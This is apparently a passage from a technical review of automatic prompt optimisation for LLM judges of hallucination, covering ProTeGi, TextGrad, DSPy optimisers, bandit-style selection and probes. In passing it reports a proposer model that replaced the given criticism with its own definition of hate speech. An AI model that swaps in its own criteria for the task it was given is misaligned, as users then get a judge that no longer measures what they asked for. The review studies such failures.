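Scoring is the expensive part. With four parent prompts and eight sampled successors each, one round has 32 candidates, and 50 runs per candidate would take 1,600 judge calls. ProTeGi therefore gives more runs to promising candidates. Its default rule picks the prompt with the highest value of

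Q(p) + c√(log t / N(p)),

where Q(p) is the prompt's average score so far, N(p) is the number of items it has run on, t is the number of the current selection step and c controls how much exploring to do. The second term is large for prompts with few runs, so a prompt with an unlucky start gets another chance. On detecting attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules, this raised the final F1 from 0.77 to 0.85 compared with an equal share of runs for every candidate.

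ProTeGi improved on the starting prompts by an average of 15.3% across four classification tasks, mostly using a January 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Pryzant and colleagues appear to have reported the best test score among the final prompts, which is higher than the average score a user would get by picking one prompt in advance.

The edits they print include some serious failures. One prompt asked whether a message was an attempt to bypass an AI system's protections. After an error on a message about child grooming, the proposer rewrote the prompt to detect messages related to grooming. Another edit changed a prompt that asked whether a statement was a lie (Yes) or not (No) into one that asked whether it was true (Yes) or false (No). Scoring should eliminate a prompt with reversed labels, because nearly all its correct verdicts count as errors, so this mistake mostly wastes model calls. A gradual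 shift in the criterion is more dangerous because it may raise the score.

### Passing criticism back through several steps

TextGrad extends the idea to systems that make several calls to language models. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, borrow the notation of calculus for a chain in which a prompt leads to a prediction and the prediction to an evaluation:

∂Evaluation/∂Prompt = ∇(Prompt, Prediction, ∂Evaluation/∂Prediction)

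Every term here is text. The last term is a criticism of the prediction, and a language model writes it after reading the evaluation. The symbol ∇ stands for another model call, in which the model reads the prompt, the prediction and that criticism, and explains how to improve the prompt. A further call rewrites the prompt accordingly. For a batch of items, the program joins the criticisms before the rewrite.

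The extra step of writing a criticism adds little for a judge that reads an answer and returns a label, because the human label already shows whether the verdict was wrong. It should be more useful when one call splits a long answer into claims and another checks each claim. The criticism can then show whether the judge missed a claim or checked it badly, so the program can edit the prompt for the call that failed.

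The user can also state constraints in words, such as "keep the last line of the output format unchanged". Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that models follow such constraints less reliably when there are many.

The comparison with gradients is limited, and *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* rejects it in its title. A small enough step in the direction given by a true gradient is guaranteed to improve the score, but a written criticism is a guess about why the judge failed, so any change based on it has to be tested in a new run.

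### Selecting worked examples

BootstrapFewShot leaves the instruction unchanged and adds examples to the prompt. According to DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family*, a copy of the judge, or a stronger model, judges the labelled training items. Whenever its verdict passes the scoring function, the optimiser saves the input and the full output as a possible example. By default, the prompt gets up to four of these, and ordinary labelled items can bring the total to 16. The optimiser removes an item from the copy's examples before testing the copy on it, so that the answer isn't in the prompt.

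If the judge returns only a label, a saved example is the same as an ordinary labelled item, because the verdict had to match the label. The method adds something when the judge also writes out its reasoning, because the saved example then includes reasoning that ended in the correct verdict, and nobody had to write it by hand. But with two labels, a judge can easily reach the right verdict for a wrong reason, and the program saves that reasoning too. The filter also favours items the judge already gets right, so the saved examples may not include borderline cases.

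Since the choice of examples matters, the random-search version builds many sets of examples and keeps the one that scores highest. It also tries the prompt with no examples and with ordinary labelled items only, which shows whether the search improved the score. If the user doesn't supply separate validation items, DSPy scores the sets on the training items. Some of those items then appear in the prompt with their correct labels, which inflates the score.

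Adding examples to a prompt can help even without any search. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used DSPy's LabeledFewShot, which inserts labelled items into the prompt without testing alternatives. With 20 items for training, the judge's average agreement with human scores on the other 10 rose from 0.80 to 0.86, though 10 items are too few to rule out chance.

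### Searching over instructions and examples together

An instruction that works well alone may work badly with a particular set of examples. MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong and colleagues introduced and DSPy now offers as MIPROv2, searches for a good combination of instruction and examples in three stages.

It first builds several sets of examples the way BootstrapFewShot does. The proposer then writes several instructions, using a summary of the dataset, a description of the program and some successful outputs. Finally, the optimiser tries combinations of one instruction and one set of examples, each on a small batch of items.

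The optimiser chooses what to try next using a statistical model called a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, which divides past trials into better and worse ones. It estimates how common each choice z is in the better group, ℓ(z), and in the worse group, g(z), and favours choices with a high ratio ℓ(z)/g(z). If one instruction appears mostly in the better trials, later trials will use it more often, with various sets of examples. At regular intervals, the optimiser takes the combination of instruction and examples with the best average score so far and tests it on the full set of items. It returns the combination that scores best in these full tests.

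Sarmah and colleagues set the number of candidates to 3 and ran 15 trials on 25 items each. That takes 375 judge calls, the same as running one prompt once over their 375 validation items, and the full runs add more. For a judge that is 80% accurate, a score from 25 items has a standard error of about 8 points, so one trial is weak evidence of how well a prompt works. The statistical model benefits from pooling results across trials. If the trials were spread evenly, each of three instructions would run on 125 items, which would cut the error to 3.6 points.

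MIPRO's statistical model can only choose among the instructions and example sets from the first two stages. If none of the instructions covers a particular kind of error, running more trials will not add the missing rule.

Working mainly with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that good examples often brought the largest gains, while instructions mattered more for tasks with conditional rules. A criterion for hallucinations usually includes such rules, for instance that a vague answer passes unless it contradicts the reference. Newer models may also need examples less. In tests by Agrawal and colleagues in 2025, an optimiser that changed only instructions beat MIPROv2, which changed both instructions and examples.

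### Learning from failures without discarding specialists

That optimiser is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto. Like ProTeGi, it shows the proposer what went wrong, but it also provides a written explanation of each result and uses a different method to choose which prompt to edit next.

GEPA splits the labelled items into a feedback set, used to write edits, and a selection set, used to compare prompts. In each round, it picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on a few feedback items, three by default in DSPy. The proposer reads the outputs, scores and explanations and writes a new instruction. If the new prompt scores higher on the same items, GEPA runs it on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set.

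The explanation returned with the score can make a large difference. If the scoring function returns only a number, the proposer gets a generic line with the score, according to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*. For a hallucination judge, a more useful explanation would be "Missed: the notice gives the ticket price but doesn't mention online sales." Agrawal and colleagues suggest using human graders' written reasons as explanations, which is a good reason to ask annotators to record why they chose a label.

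To choose the next prompt to edit, GEPA looks for prompts that are the best, or tied for the best, on at least one selection item. Suppose that three prompts get these results on four items:

| Prompt | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | 75% |
| B | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | 50% |
| C | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 50% |

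Prompt C drops out because A does at least as well on every item and better on one. B has the same average as C but stays, because only B gets item 4 right. A is among the best on three items and B on two, so GEPA edits A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. An optimiser that always edited the top scorer would never return to B, although B may contain a useful rule that A lacks. GEPA can also merge prompts, but it does so by combining whole instructions from different parts of a system, which helps little when a judge has only one instruction.

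On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this way of choosing prompts raised scores by an average of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always editing the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the top four, as ProTeGi does. On six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA gained 12.2 points, TextGrad 6.1 and MIPROv2 5.6. The tasks included finding documents, solving maths problems and protecting private information, but not judging other models' answers. The results also come from GEPA's developers.

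Wrong labels are a particular problem for GEPA. If a selection item is mislabelled, the only prompt to match its label may be one that judges the item incorrectly. GEPA then keeps that prompt and may build on it. The prompt is unlikely to have the best average score, but any edits to it use up part of the budget.

### Optimisers adapted for judges

Most of this research tuned models that answer questions or classify short texts. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) adapts several optimisers to LLM judges, mainly by running them repeatedly. A judge in use has to rate new kinds of conversation over time, so a prompt that once produced ratings in line with human ones may stop doing so. The system therefore collects ratings continuously and updates the prompt at intervals. At each update, it writes new prompts using the ratings collected since the last update and compares those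 prompts on the previous batch of ratings.

Their Rubric Synthesis method also restricts the optimiser to changing the scoring rules. The rest of the prompt stays fixed, which protects the output format. A strong model writes twelve new versions of the rules, six from scratch and six by revising the current ones, and the program tests them alongside the current version and keeps the best. For a hallucination judge, however, the scoring rules would define what counts as a hallucination, so this method could still change that definition.

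Kleinkop and colleagues describe two further adaptations, both from earlier work. HPSS divides a judge's prompt into parts, such as the criteria, the rating scale and the order of the components, and searches over versions of each. The other method selects a varied set of items on which the judge is uncertain, and people label those first.

Kleinkop and colleagues tested 23 optimiser configurations on German and English customer-service chats, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The judges were GPT-5.4-nano and a version of Gemma 4. No optimiser was best for both judges, and only two configurations, both using Rubric Synthesis, offered a good trade-off between error and cost with both. With Gemma, the medium version of SIMBA, an optimiser that adds one rule or example at a time, used 18.7 million tokens. The large version used 26.3 million but did no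 better.

The researchers then changed the mix of high and low ratings partway through. In one set of runs with the GPT judge, medium-sized Rubric Synthesis had 58% less error than the original prompt just before the change but 12% more just after it, probably because the new rules had become too specific to the earlier chats, although the experiment doesn't prove this. By the end, after further updates, its error was 25% below the original prompt's. With the most sensitive setting, updating whenever recent errors exceeded a threshold, instead of on a fixed schedule, lowered the average error over the whole run from 0.53 to 0.47. That setting needs more updates and a steady supply of human ratings, which the experiment provided immediately for every chat.

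### Choices that the user has to make

**The score** determines which prompts count as improvements, and an optimiser will maximise a bad score as efficiently as a good one. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score on competition maths problems, GEPA added irrelevant facts about honey and dolphins to the prompt, and GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%.

When optimising prompts for hallucination judges, the usual fault is choosing an instruction that only makes the judge stricter. Lemos, Alves and Ferraz (2025), in *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?*, selected examples for a GPT-4o-mini judge of data-analysis code. Its original prompt already caught every hallucination in the test, which left little room to improve recall. Selecting examples for recall gave a precision of 63.7%, compared with 75.5% when selecting for correct verdicts. When hallucinations are rare, optimising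 for plain accuracy can make the judge too lenient. Balanced accuracy avoids both extremes. If misses and false alarms are not equally harmful, the user can weight them accordingly.

**The items shown to the proposer** affect the edits it writes. The original instruction in the museum example made 12 misses and 9 false alarms. If the proposer reads three of these 21 errors at random, it gets three misses 17% of the time and three false alarms 6% of the time. So in nearly a quarter of rounds, the errors are all of one kind, and the obvious advice is to make the judge stricter or more lenient. A batch with both kinds of error, and a few correct verdicts for contrast, encourages rules that separate the two. DSPy's version of GEPA, however, leaves out items with a perfect score so that the proposer doesn't change what already works. A batch from a single topic can also produce rules that apply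 only to that topic, like the one about grooming.

**The proposing model** can differ from the judge. DSPy recommends a strong model for the occasional work of writing edits and a cheap one for the many scoring runs. The scoring runs must still use the model that will serve as the judge, since the best prompt varies by model. A weak proposer may produce little more than paraphrases of the existing prompt. A strong one can introduce its own interpretation of the task. ProTeGi's proposer, for example, redefined hate speech using its prior knowledge instead of the criticism it was given. Someone should therefore compare the winning prompt with the written criterion before using it.

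With a fixed budget, testing more candidate prompts means testing each on fewer items. For a system with two prompts and 100 examples, DSPy estimates that GEPA's light setting tries 6 candidates in about 1,330 runs, and its heavy setting tries 18 in about 2,045. Using a larger budget only to test more candidates on the same items worsens the winner's curse.

**The stopping rule** can be a fixed number of rounds, a target score, or several rounds without improvement. A target score on the development items is risky because the search may reach it by luck. In the ProTeGi experiments, performance on test items peaked after about three rounds on all four datasets. A user can score each round's best prompt on separate development items and stop when that score levels off.

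## Choosing from a fixed set of prompts, and learning prompts as vectors

An optimiser that writes its own instructions may change the criterion. Choosing from a fixed list of prompts avoids this, because someone can read the whole list first and delete any prompt with the wrong criterion. But the result can't be better than the best prompt on the list.

### Testing every template

If there are only a few templates, a developer can run them all on the same labelled items and keep the highest-scoring one for each judge. *FlashAttention with Statistics*, from October 2026, reports choosing this way among four templates for nine judges of 4 to 9 billion parameters. With each template, the judge decides whether a source supports an answer.

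| Template | Contents | Judges for which it won |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A short definition of a hallucinated answer | Gemma-4-E4B, Command-R7B |
| Claims | A rule that the document must state or entail every claim | Phi-4-mini |
| Strict | A longer list of rules, including rules for arithmetic, refusals and answers to the wrong question | Granite-4.2-8B, Ministral-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Strict few-shot | The Strict rules and eight worked examples | Qwen3.5-9B, Falcon-H1-7B, GLM-4-9B |

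The study reports each judge's scores only with its winning template, so the gap between templates is unknown. The choice may matter very little for the weakest judges. Even with its winning template, Phi-4-mini had an AUROC of only 0.55 on a set of answers based on documents, where guessing gives 0.50. Qwen3.5-9B reached 0.91 on the same set. The researchers also chose one template per judge across three benchmarks, and a judge might have done better with a different template for each.

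The four templates set slightly different criteria. Under Strict, the judge should flag a refusal if the source clearly contains the answer, whereas Claims doesn't treat omissions as errors, so a bare "I can't answer that" should pass. A template may score highest because its rule for refusals happens to match the benchmark's labels. Developers can spot such differences by reading the templates first, and those who have already chosen a criterion should make every template follow it before comparing scores.

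### Successive halving

Testing four templates on 480 items takes 1,920 calls to the judge. Testing 32 templates takes 15,360, and most of those calls go to templates that were unlikely to score best. Successive halving avoids many of these calls by testing all the templates on a few items, dropping the worse half, and testing the rest on more items.

| Round | Prompts left | Items per prompt so far | New calls |
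|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 30 | 960 |
| 2 | 16 | 60 | 480 |
| 3 | 8 | 120 | 480 |
| 4 | 4 | 240 | 480 |
| 5 | 2 | 480 | 480 |

The total is 2,880 calls, less than a fifth of the number in the full test. This assumes that the program keeps the earlier verdicts and runs each surviving prompt only on the added items. If every round used a completely new set of items, the total would be 4,800.

All the prompts in a round should be tested on the same items, so that none gets an easier set. The items should also be in random order, because if the first 30 come from one topic, the first round will favour prompts that suit that topic. The winner's curse still applies, so the final accuracy has to be measured on a test set.

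### When the best prompt drops out early

The first round eliminates half of the prompts after only 30 items, when the scores are least reliable. Suppose one prompt is 83% accurate and the other 31 are all 80% accurate, with a correlation of 0.75 between their errors. On 30 items, the random error that each prompt's score doesn't share with the others has a standard deviation of about 3.7 points, which is more than the best prompt's 3-point lead. The best prompt is eliminated if it scores below the median of the others, which happens about 21% of the time in the first round alone.

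With a lead of 5 points, the risk in that round falls to about 9%, and with a lead of 10 points it is below 1%. With a lead of 1 point, it is nearly 40%, but losing the best prompt then lowers accuracy by only one point. Halving is therefore safest when the list contains some clearly bad prompts, and least reliable when all the prompts are close paraphrases.

The first round is less reliable when hallucinations are rare. If one answer in five is hallucinated, 30 items contain about six hallucinated answers, and a single verdict changes recall by 17 percentage points. A developer who selects prompts by balanced accuracy can instead start with 15 hallucinated answers and 15 non-hallucinated ones.

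Starting with more items or dropping fewer prompts per round also lowers the risk, but takes more evaluations. Hyperband instead runs successive halving several times with different starting points, for example many prompts on few items in one run and few prompts on many items in another. *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* (Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues, 2024) combines Hyperband with a statistical model that predicts which untested prompts are promising.

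The experiments covered ten tasks, including school science and mathematics but not hallucination detection, and used models that are now old. Each task had 250 prompts, made by pairing five instructions with 50 sets of worked examples, and each method was allowed as many calls as a full test of 25 prompts would need. On a scale where the best prompt has an error of 0 and the worst an error of 1, the average test error was 0.214 for testing prompts at random, 0.159 for successive halving and 0.150 for the new method. With a quarter as many calls, the new method's error was about 24% lower than that of successive halving. With the full number of calls, its typical gain over successive halving was close to zero for all three models, so the added complexity is worth considering mainly when calls are very scarce.

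No elimination schedule is best in every case. *Box Thirding* (2026) cites a proof that, for any selection method, testing all candidates equally does better in at least one situation. *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* (2026) improved on an older elimination method in many but not all simulated cases, and left the choice between early and late elimination open.

### Prompts as slot machines

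Statisticians study this problem as best-arm identification, in which a player has a limited number of pulls to find the slot machine ("one-armed bandit") with the highest average payout. Here each prompt is a machine, and a pull means running it on one labelled item. Two strategies are successive halving and successive rejects, which drops only the worst prompt in each round. Both require the total budget to be set in advance, as *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification* (2025) points out, so a developer can't simply stop early when the money runs out.

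Pryzant and colleagues noticed the connection in 2023. They also acknowledged that their optimiser's default rule, which gives extra runs to prompts with high or uncertain scores, comes from a different problem. The rule suits a gambler who keeps the winnings from every pull of a slot machine, whereas a developer searching for a prompt benefits only from the final choice.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, tested whether this distinction matters. They gave each method 30 prompts and 150 calls on 12 language tasks, such as spotting rhymes. With GPT-3.5, the prompts chosen by successive halving scored on average 15% higher than those chosen by dividing the calls equally, and 5% higher than those chosen by the gambler's rule. Results with Llama 2 were similar.

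With this budget, halving has five rounds of 30 calls, so in the first round it drops half of the prompts after testing each on a single item. It can still do well because the prompts differed greatly in quality. On one task, in which the model names the larger of two animals, the average accuracy of the chosen prompt ranged from 56% to 84% depending on the selection method. Detection prompts with the same criterion are probably much closer in quality, and a developer would learn almost nothing about them from a single item. The advantage also shrank as the budget grew, and at 30 items per prompt all the methods, including dividing the budget equally, did about equally well.

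With 150 prompts and 100 calls, some prompts never run. Shi and colleagues converted the text of each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicted the scores of untested prompts from those of similar ones. This beat earlier embedding-based methods by 16% to 45%. The approach is risky for detection prompts, because two prompts with similar embeddings can differ greatly in accuracy. For example, adding "if it is true" to a sentence about missing information hardly changes the text but can change the criterion.

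### Adding a limit on false alarms

A developer often wants the prompt with the highest recall among those that keep the false-alarm rate below, say, 10%. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adapts elimination to this kind of goal. After each round, the program ranks the prompts that appear to meet the limit by their main score, then places those that appear to break it below them, ordered by how close they are to meeting it. It then drops prompts from the bottom. A prompt that catches every hallucination by flagging nearly everything would therefore rank low.

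Li and colleagues tested this on summaries written by two small 2024 models, with up to 100 prompts. The main score was word overlap with a reference summary, and the limit was on length. In its two most favourable settings, with about ten items per prompt, the method recovered over 80% and over 90% of the best permitted prompt's score, compared with 20% to 50% when every prompt was tested equally. The gap is large partly because a chosen prompt that clearly broke the limit scored zero. The scoring allowed small violations, which a team with a strict limit on false alarms might not accept. A prompt near the limit may also have passed by luck, so the test has to cover the limit as well as the main score.

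### Searching over the judge's other settings

Researchers can use elimination to choose a judge's model and output format as well as its prompt. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) searched 4,480 configurations of a judge that decides which of two answers people would prefer. The configurations combined 80 prompts with seven open models, four temperatures, and a choice between judging the pair once or in both orders. The 80 prompts came from combining five output formats with four on-or-off options, such as asking for an explanation.

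The program ran all 4,480 configurations on 400 comparisons, the best 1,200 on 1,200 comparisons, and the best 400 on 3,548. It ranked them by agreement with people and by cost. The researchers estimate that the search cost about $2,000 and that the usual methods for evaluating judges would have cost about $2 million. Dropping configurations after each round explains only a small part of that saving. Testing every configuration on all 3,548 comparisons would take 15.9 million judgments, and the three rounds take at most 4.7 million. Most of the remaining saving probably comes from using cheaper judges and from scoring each judge on individual comparisons instead of having it rank dozens of models.

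To see which settings mattered, Salinas and colleagues counted how often each one appeared among the 100 best configurations in the first round. The choice of model mattered most, and the output format nearly as much. Scoring each answer from 0 to 10 worked better than naming the better one. Higher temperatures worsened results, as did asking the judge for an explanation or for its own answer. Including an example in the prompt improved results with large models but worsened them with small ones. Prompts that worked well with one small model tended to work well with other small models, and the same was true of large models.

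On 3,000 new comparisons, the best large judge found by the search agreed with people 49% of the time, with ties as a third possible outcome. An existing judge design, Arena-Hard, reached 50% at two and a half times the price, and always choosing the longer answer reached 42%. So on this set, the search found judges that were cheaper but no more accurate. All the models date from 2024, and the researchers warn that their conclusions may not hold for models trained to reason. *JudgeArena* (2026), a software package for evaluating judges, still uses the design found by the search as its default instead of repeating the search.

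For hallucination detection, the procedure is more useful than the winning settings, because a judge that checks one answer has no answer order to reverse and no second answer to score. The search also didn't vary the wording of a criterion, so its results don't measure how much a paraphrase would matter.

### Choosing a template by its effect inside the model

The methods so far use the judge's verdicts to choose a prompt. One can also choose a prompt by its effect on the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. A small classifier, or probe, can learn from labelled examples to use these numbers to tell hallucinated answers from sound ones. The probe gives the verdict and the model writes nothing, so the result is not an LLM judge. The method requires access to the model's internals, which rules out commercial models that return only text.

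Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, used this approach with Llama 2, a model from 2023. They had GPT-4o write ten templates that all ask whether a statement is correct. For each template, they inserted labelled true and false statements and recorded the final layer's hidden state at the last token. Let v̄⁺ be the average state for true statements and v̄⁻ the average for false ones. The difference

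θ = v̄⁺ − v̄⁻

is the direction that leads from false to true. If Σ is the covariance matrix of all the states, which records how they vary, the score of a template is

R = V_θ / V_T, where V_θ = θᵀΣθ / ‖θ‖² and V_T = trace(Σ).

V_θ is the variance along θ, the direction from false to true, and V_T is the total variance. A V_θ/V_T ratio of 0.15 means that 15% of the variance lies along θ. The researchers kept the template with the highest ratio.

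A high ratio doesn't guarantee that the two groups are well separated. With equal numbers of true and false statements, V_θ equals ‖θ‖²/4 plus the variance within the groups along θ. The first term grows as the group averages move apart, but the second grows as each group spreads out, which makes the two groups overlap more.

The table compares the ratios with the accuracy of a simple probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on one topic, such as cities, and tested on five others.

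| Template | Ratio R | Accuracy on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| X (chosen) | 0.151 | 75.2% |
| IV | 0.141 | 74.0% |
| II | 0.131 | 76.8% |
| III | 0.129 | 73.0% |
| VIII | 0.127 | 71.6% |
| IX | 0.123 | 70.0% |
| VI | 0.117 | 77.5% |
| I | 0.109 | 72.2% |
| VII | 0.104 | 69.3% |
| V | 0.088 | 70.0% |
| Statement alone | 0.073 | 55.7% |

The chosen template came third in accuracy, and the most accurate one, VI, was seventh by ratio. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between ratio and accuracy, but this includes the statement without any template, which is low on both. Among the ten templates alone, the correlation is about 0.56, which could be chance with so few templates. The chosen template scored 2.3 points above the average template, which scored 17.2 points above using no template. The researchers calculated the ratios on the same six topics they used for testing, which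 may make the choice look slightly better than it is.

The benefit of adding a question was more consistent. The chosen template raised the accuracy of a small neural network trained on the hidden states from 65.6% to 77.4% on new topics. When Zhang and colleagues trained the network on plain affirmative statements and tested it on negated and compound ones, the template raised accuracy from 50.3% to 67.3%. Asking Llama 2 the question directly and comparing its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" was 61.7% accurate on the new topics, so the hidden states evidently held information that the model's own answer did not reflect.

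Newer models show a similar gap. *FlashAttention with Statistics* tested four Qwen3 models, and probes beat prompting the same models as judges in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On one benchmark, Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.835 as a prompted judge and 0.881 with a probe. But the probes were trained on the labelled training items, while the judges' prompts used those items only for choosing a template. A better judge can also close the gap. Qwen3.5-9B reached 0.91 with a prompt on the document-based answers, where no probe on the Qwen3 models exceeded 0.88.

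### Learning the prompt as vectors

A prompt can also consist of vectors. Before a model processes a text, it converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Training can adjust these numbers in tiny steps using gradients, which aren't available in a search over wordings. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) inserted a few extra vectors into the input, usually at the beginning, and trained them together with a probe while leaving the language model unchanged.

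If h is the hidden state that the probe reads, the estimated probability of a hallucination is

p̂ = σ(wᵀh),

where w is the probe's list of weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. An ordinary probe learns only w. Here training also adjusts the inserted vectors, which changes h. With M vectors of d numbers each, there are Md + d + 1 numbers to learn. For five vectors and Qwen3-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, that is 24,577, a tiny fraction of the model's 8 billion.

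The labels indicate whether the model's own answer was right. A program assigned them by searching the reply for the reference answer or by comparing the final number or letter with the answer key. Because the labels measure factual correctness, the results don't show whether learned vectors help detect answers that are unfaithful to a document. The three datasets were TriviaQA, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions), each with 6,473 to 10,000 training items. The table gives AUROC on new questions from the same dataset, with the ordinary probe before the arrow and the learned vectors after it.

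| Model | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.766 → 0.793 | 0.821 → 0.879 | 0.514 → 0.519 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.762 → 0.856 | 0.776 → 0.839 | 0.700 → 0.734 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.755 → 0.868 | 0.704 → 0.783 | 0.737 → 0.838 |

Eight of the nine gains are statistically reliable. The exception is the smallest model on medical questions, where both detectors performed close to chance. The gains did not carry over well to other kinds of question. Mrykhin and Malykh trained detectors based on Gemma 3 12B on two of the datasets and tested them on the third. The vectors raised AUROC from 0.549 to 0.625 on TriviaQA and from 0.512 to 0.527 on MedQA, but lowered it from 0.568 to 0.516 on GSM8K. Even the highest of these scores, 0.625, is too low for practical use.

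The detector can also make its prediction before the model has answered. In eight of nine cases, the learned vectors did better without the answer than an ordinary probe did with the answer available. Predicting this early is useful for deciding when to send a question to a stronger model. The result also suggests that the detector partly measures whether the model is likely to know the answer, which is different from finding an error in a particular text.

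A detector trained on one model's answers can check another model's answers, and on TriviaQA the largest detector was usually the best regardless of which model wrote the answer. A team could therefore use an open model to check a commercial model's output. Training took about 85 minutes on one graphics processor for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, but about 27 hours for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K.

The learned vectors don't correspond to words, so nobody can read them to find out what rule the detector applies. If a team later decides that true additions should pass, it has to relabel the training answers and retrain the vectors, whereas with a written detection prompt it could edit a sentence.

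## What prompt optimisation has achieved in hallucination detection

Few researchers have run an optimiser on a hallucination-detection prompt and measured the result on new items. The tests from 2024 and 2025 used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, which are now old. Two tests from 2026 used newer but small or cheap judges. The reported effects range from no change to a large drop in missed hallucinations, and some gains look smaller when the published numbers are checked against each other.

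### Two accuracy figures for one test

Sarmah and colleagues compared six DSPy optimisers on HaluBench, a set of about 15,000 answers from six older datasets, with human labels for whether each answer is faithful to a document. They dropped answers of three tokens or fewer and sampled 1,500 of the rest, using 750 for training, 375 for adjusting the optimisers' settings and 375 for the test. The optimisers maximised the accuracy of the judge, GPT-4o, which saw the document and the answer but not the question.

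| Prompt | Accuracy | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 80.9% | 0.809 |
| DSPy program, not optimised | 82.1% | 0.792 |
| COPRO | 82.1% | 0.792 |
| BootstrapFewShot | 81.6% | 0.760 |
| Examples most similar to each item | 83.5% | 0.775 |
| BootstrapFewShot with random search | 84.0% | 0.816 |
| BootstrapFewShot with statistical search | 85.6% | 0.805 |
| MIPROv2 | 85.9% | 0.819 |

Micro F1 pools the errors for both labels before computing precision and recall. When each item has exactly one label, a wrong verdict counts as a false positive for the label the judge chose and a false negative for the correct label. Pooled precision and recall then both equal accuracy, so the accuracy and micro F1 columns should match. They match only for the hand-written prompt, which ran outside DSPy. MIPROv2 beat that prompt by 5.0 points in accuracy and 1.0 point in micro F1.

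Badly formatted verdicts may explain part of the gap. Macro F1, which averages over every label that occurs, is only 0.41 for MIPROv2. It would be this low if a few replies contained something other than the two permitted labels and the program counted each variant as a separate class. A lenient accuracy check could have accepted some of those replies. But the two search versions of BootstrapFewShot have normal macro F1 scores, and their columns still differ by 2 and 5 points, so there must be another cause. Sarmah and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy.

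The fairest comparison is with the unoptimised DSPy program in the same column, because DSPy changes the prompt's layout and adds a request for reasoning before any optimiser runs. Compared with that program, MIPROv2 gained 14 items out of 375 by accuracy, or 10 by micro F1. A net gain of 14 is significant by McNemar's test only if there are at most 51 items that one prompt got right and the other got wrong, and the study doesn't report that number. MIPROv2 was also the best of six optimisers on the same test items, so its lead is probably somewhat inflated. COPRO has the same overall scores as the unoptimised program, which suggests that it found nothing better and kept the original instruction.

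### Gains on one source, losses on another

On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, micro F1 rose from 0.82 with the hand-written prompt to 0.92 with MIPROv2. On RAGTruth, a set of answers based on documents, it fell from 0.91 to 0.82. The published fractions imply the following numbers of correct verdicts.

| Source | Items | Hand-written | DSPy, not optimised | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 252 | 200 of 249 | 201 | 202 |
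| PubMedQA | 39 | 32 | 33 | 36 |
| RAGTruth | 35 | 32 | 28 | 29 |
| CovidQA | 31 | 30 | 25 | 28 |
| DROP | 12 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| FinanceBench | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 375 | 301 of 372 | 297 | 307 |

The ten-point gain on PubMedQA amounts to four items, and the nine-point loss on RAGTruth to three. On FinanceBench, a single verdict moves the score by 17 points. The middle column shows that the RAGTruth loss occurred before optimisation. Correct verdicts fell from 32 to 28 when the researchers moved the task into DSPy, and MIPROv2 then recovered one. The drop on CovidQA follows the same pattern. In this experiment, therefore, the change of layout and the request for reasoning caused the drops on both sources.

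Sarmah and colleagues still suspect that optimisers maximising the overall score may pick their worked examples from sources where the judge already does well and neglect the others. This is plausible because HaluEval supplies two thirds of the items, so an edit that corrects five HaluEval verdicts is worth keeping even if it spoils four of the six FinanceBench verdicts. They suggest drawing examples from every source in proportion, but they did not test this, and FinanceBench would still have almost no influence on the score.

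### Marking the hallucinated words

Some judges have to find the hallucinated words, not only decide whether an answer contains any. Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, describe a system for a competition on this task in 14 languages. The system searches the web for evidence, asks a language model to list the passages that the evidence doesn't support, and locates those passages in the answer. The researchers used MIPROv2 to tune the prompt for listing unsupported passages.

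The main score, overlap, is the number of characters marked by both the judge and the annotators, divided by the number marked by either. With GPT-4o as the judge, optimisation raised overlap in nine languages, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. The changes ranged from −0.03 in French to +0.07 in Persian and Italian, and averaged about +0.02.

A second score is the correlation between the judge's confidence and the share of annotators who marked each passage. It rose in 13 of the 14 languages, and by 0.075 on average across all 14, although the optimiser was maximising overlap in every language except English. The tuned prompts may therefore have improved the judge's confidence scores more than its choice of which words to mark.

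The English results also show that a gain can shrink considerably on new items. With overlap as the target, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.44 to 0.57 on the validation items but only from 0.55 to 0.60 on the test items. The test items were evidently easier, since the untuned prompt scored much higher on them. That difference may explain the smaller gain, but selection bias would have the same effect.

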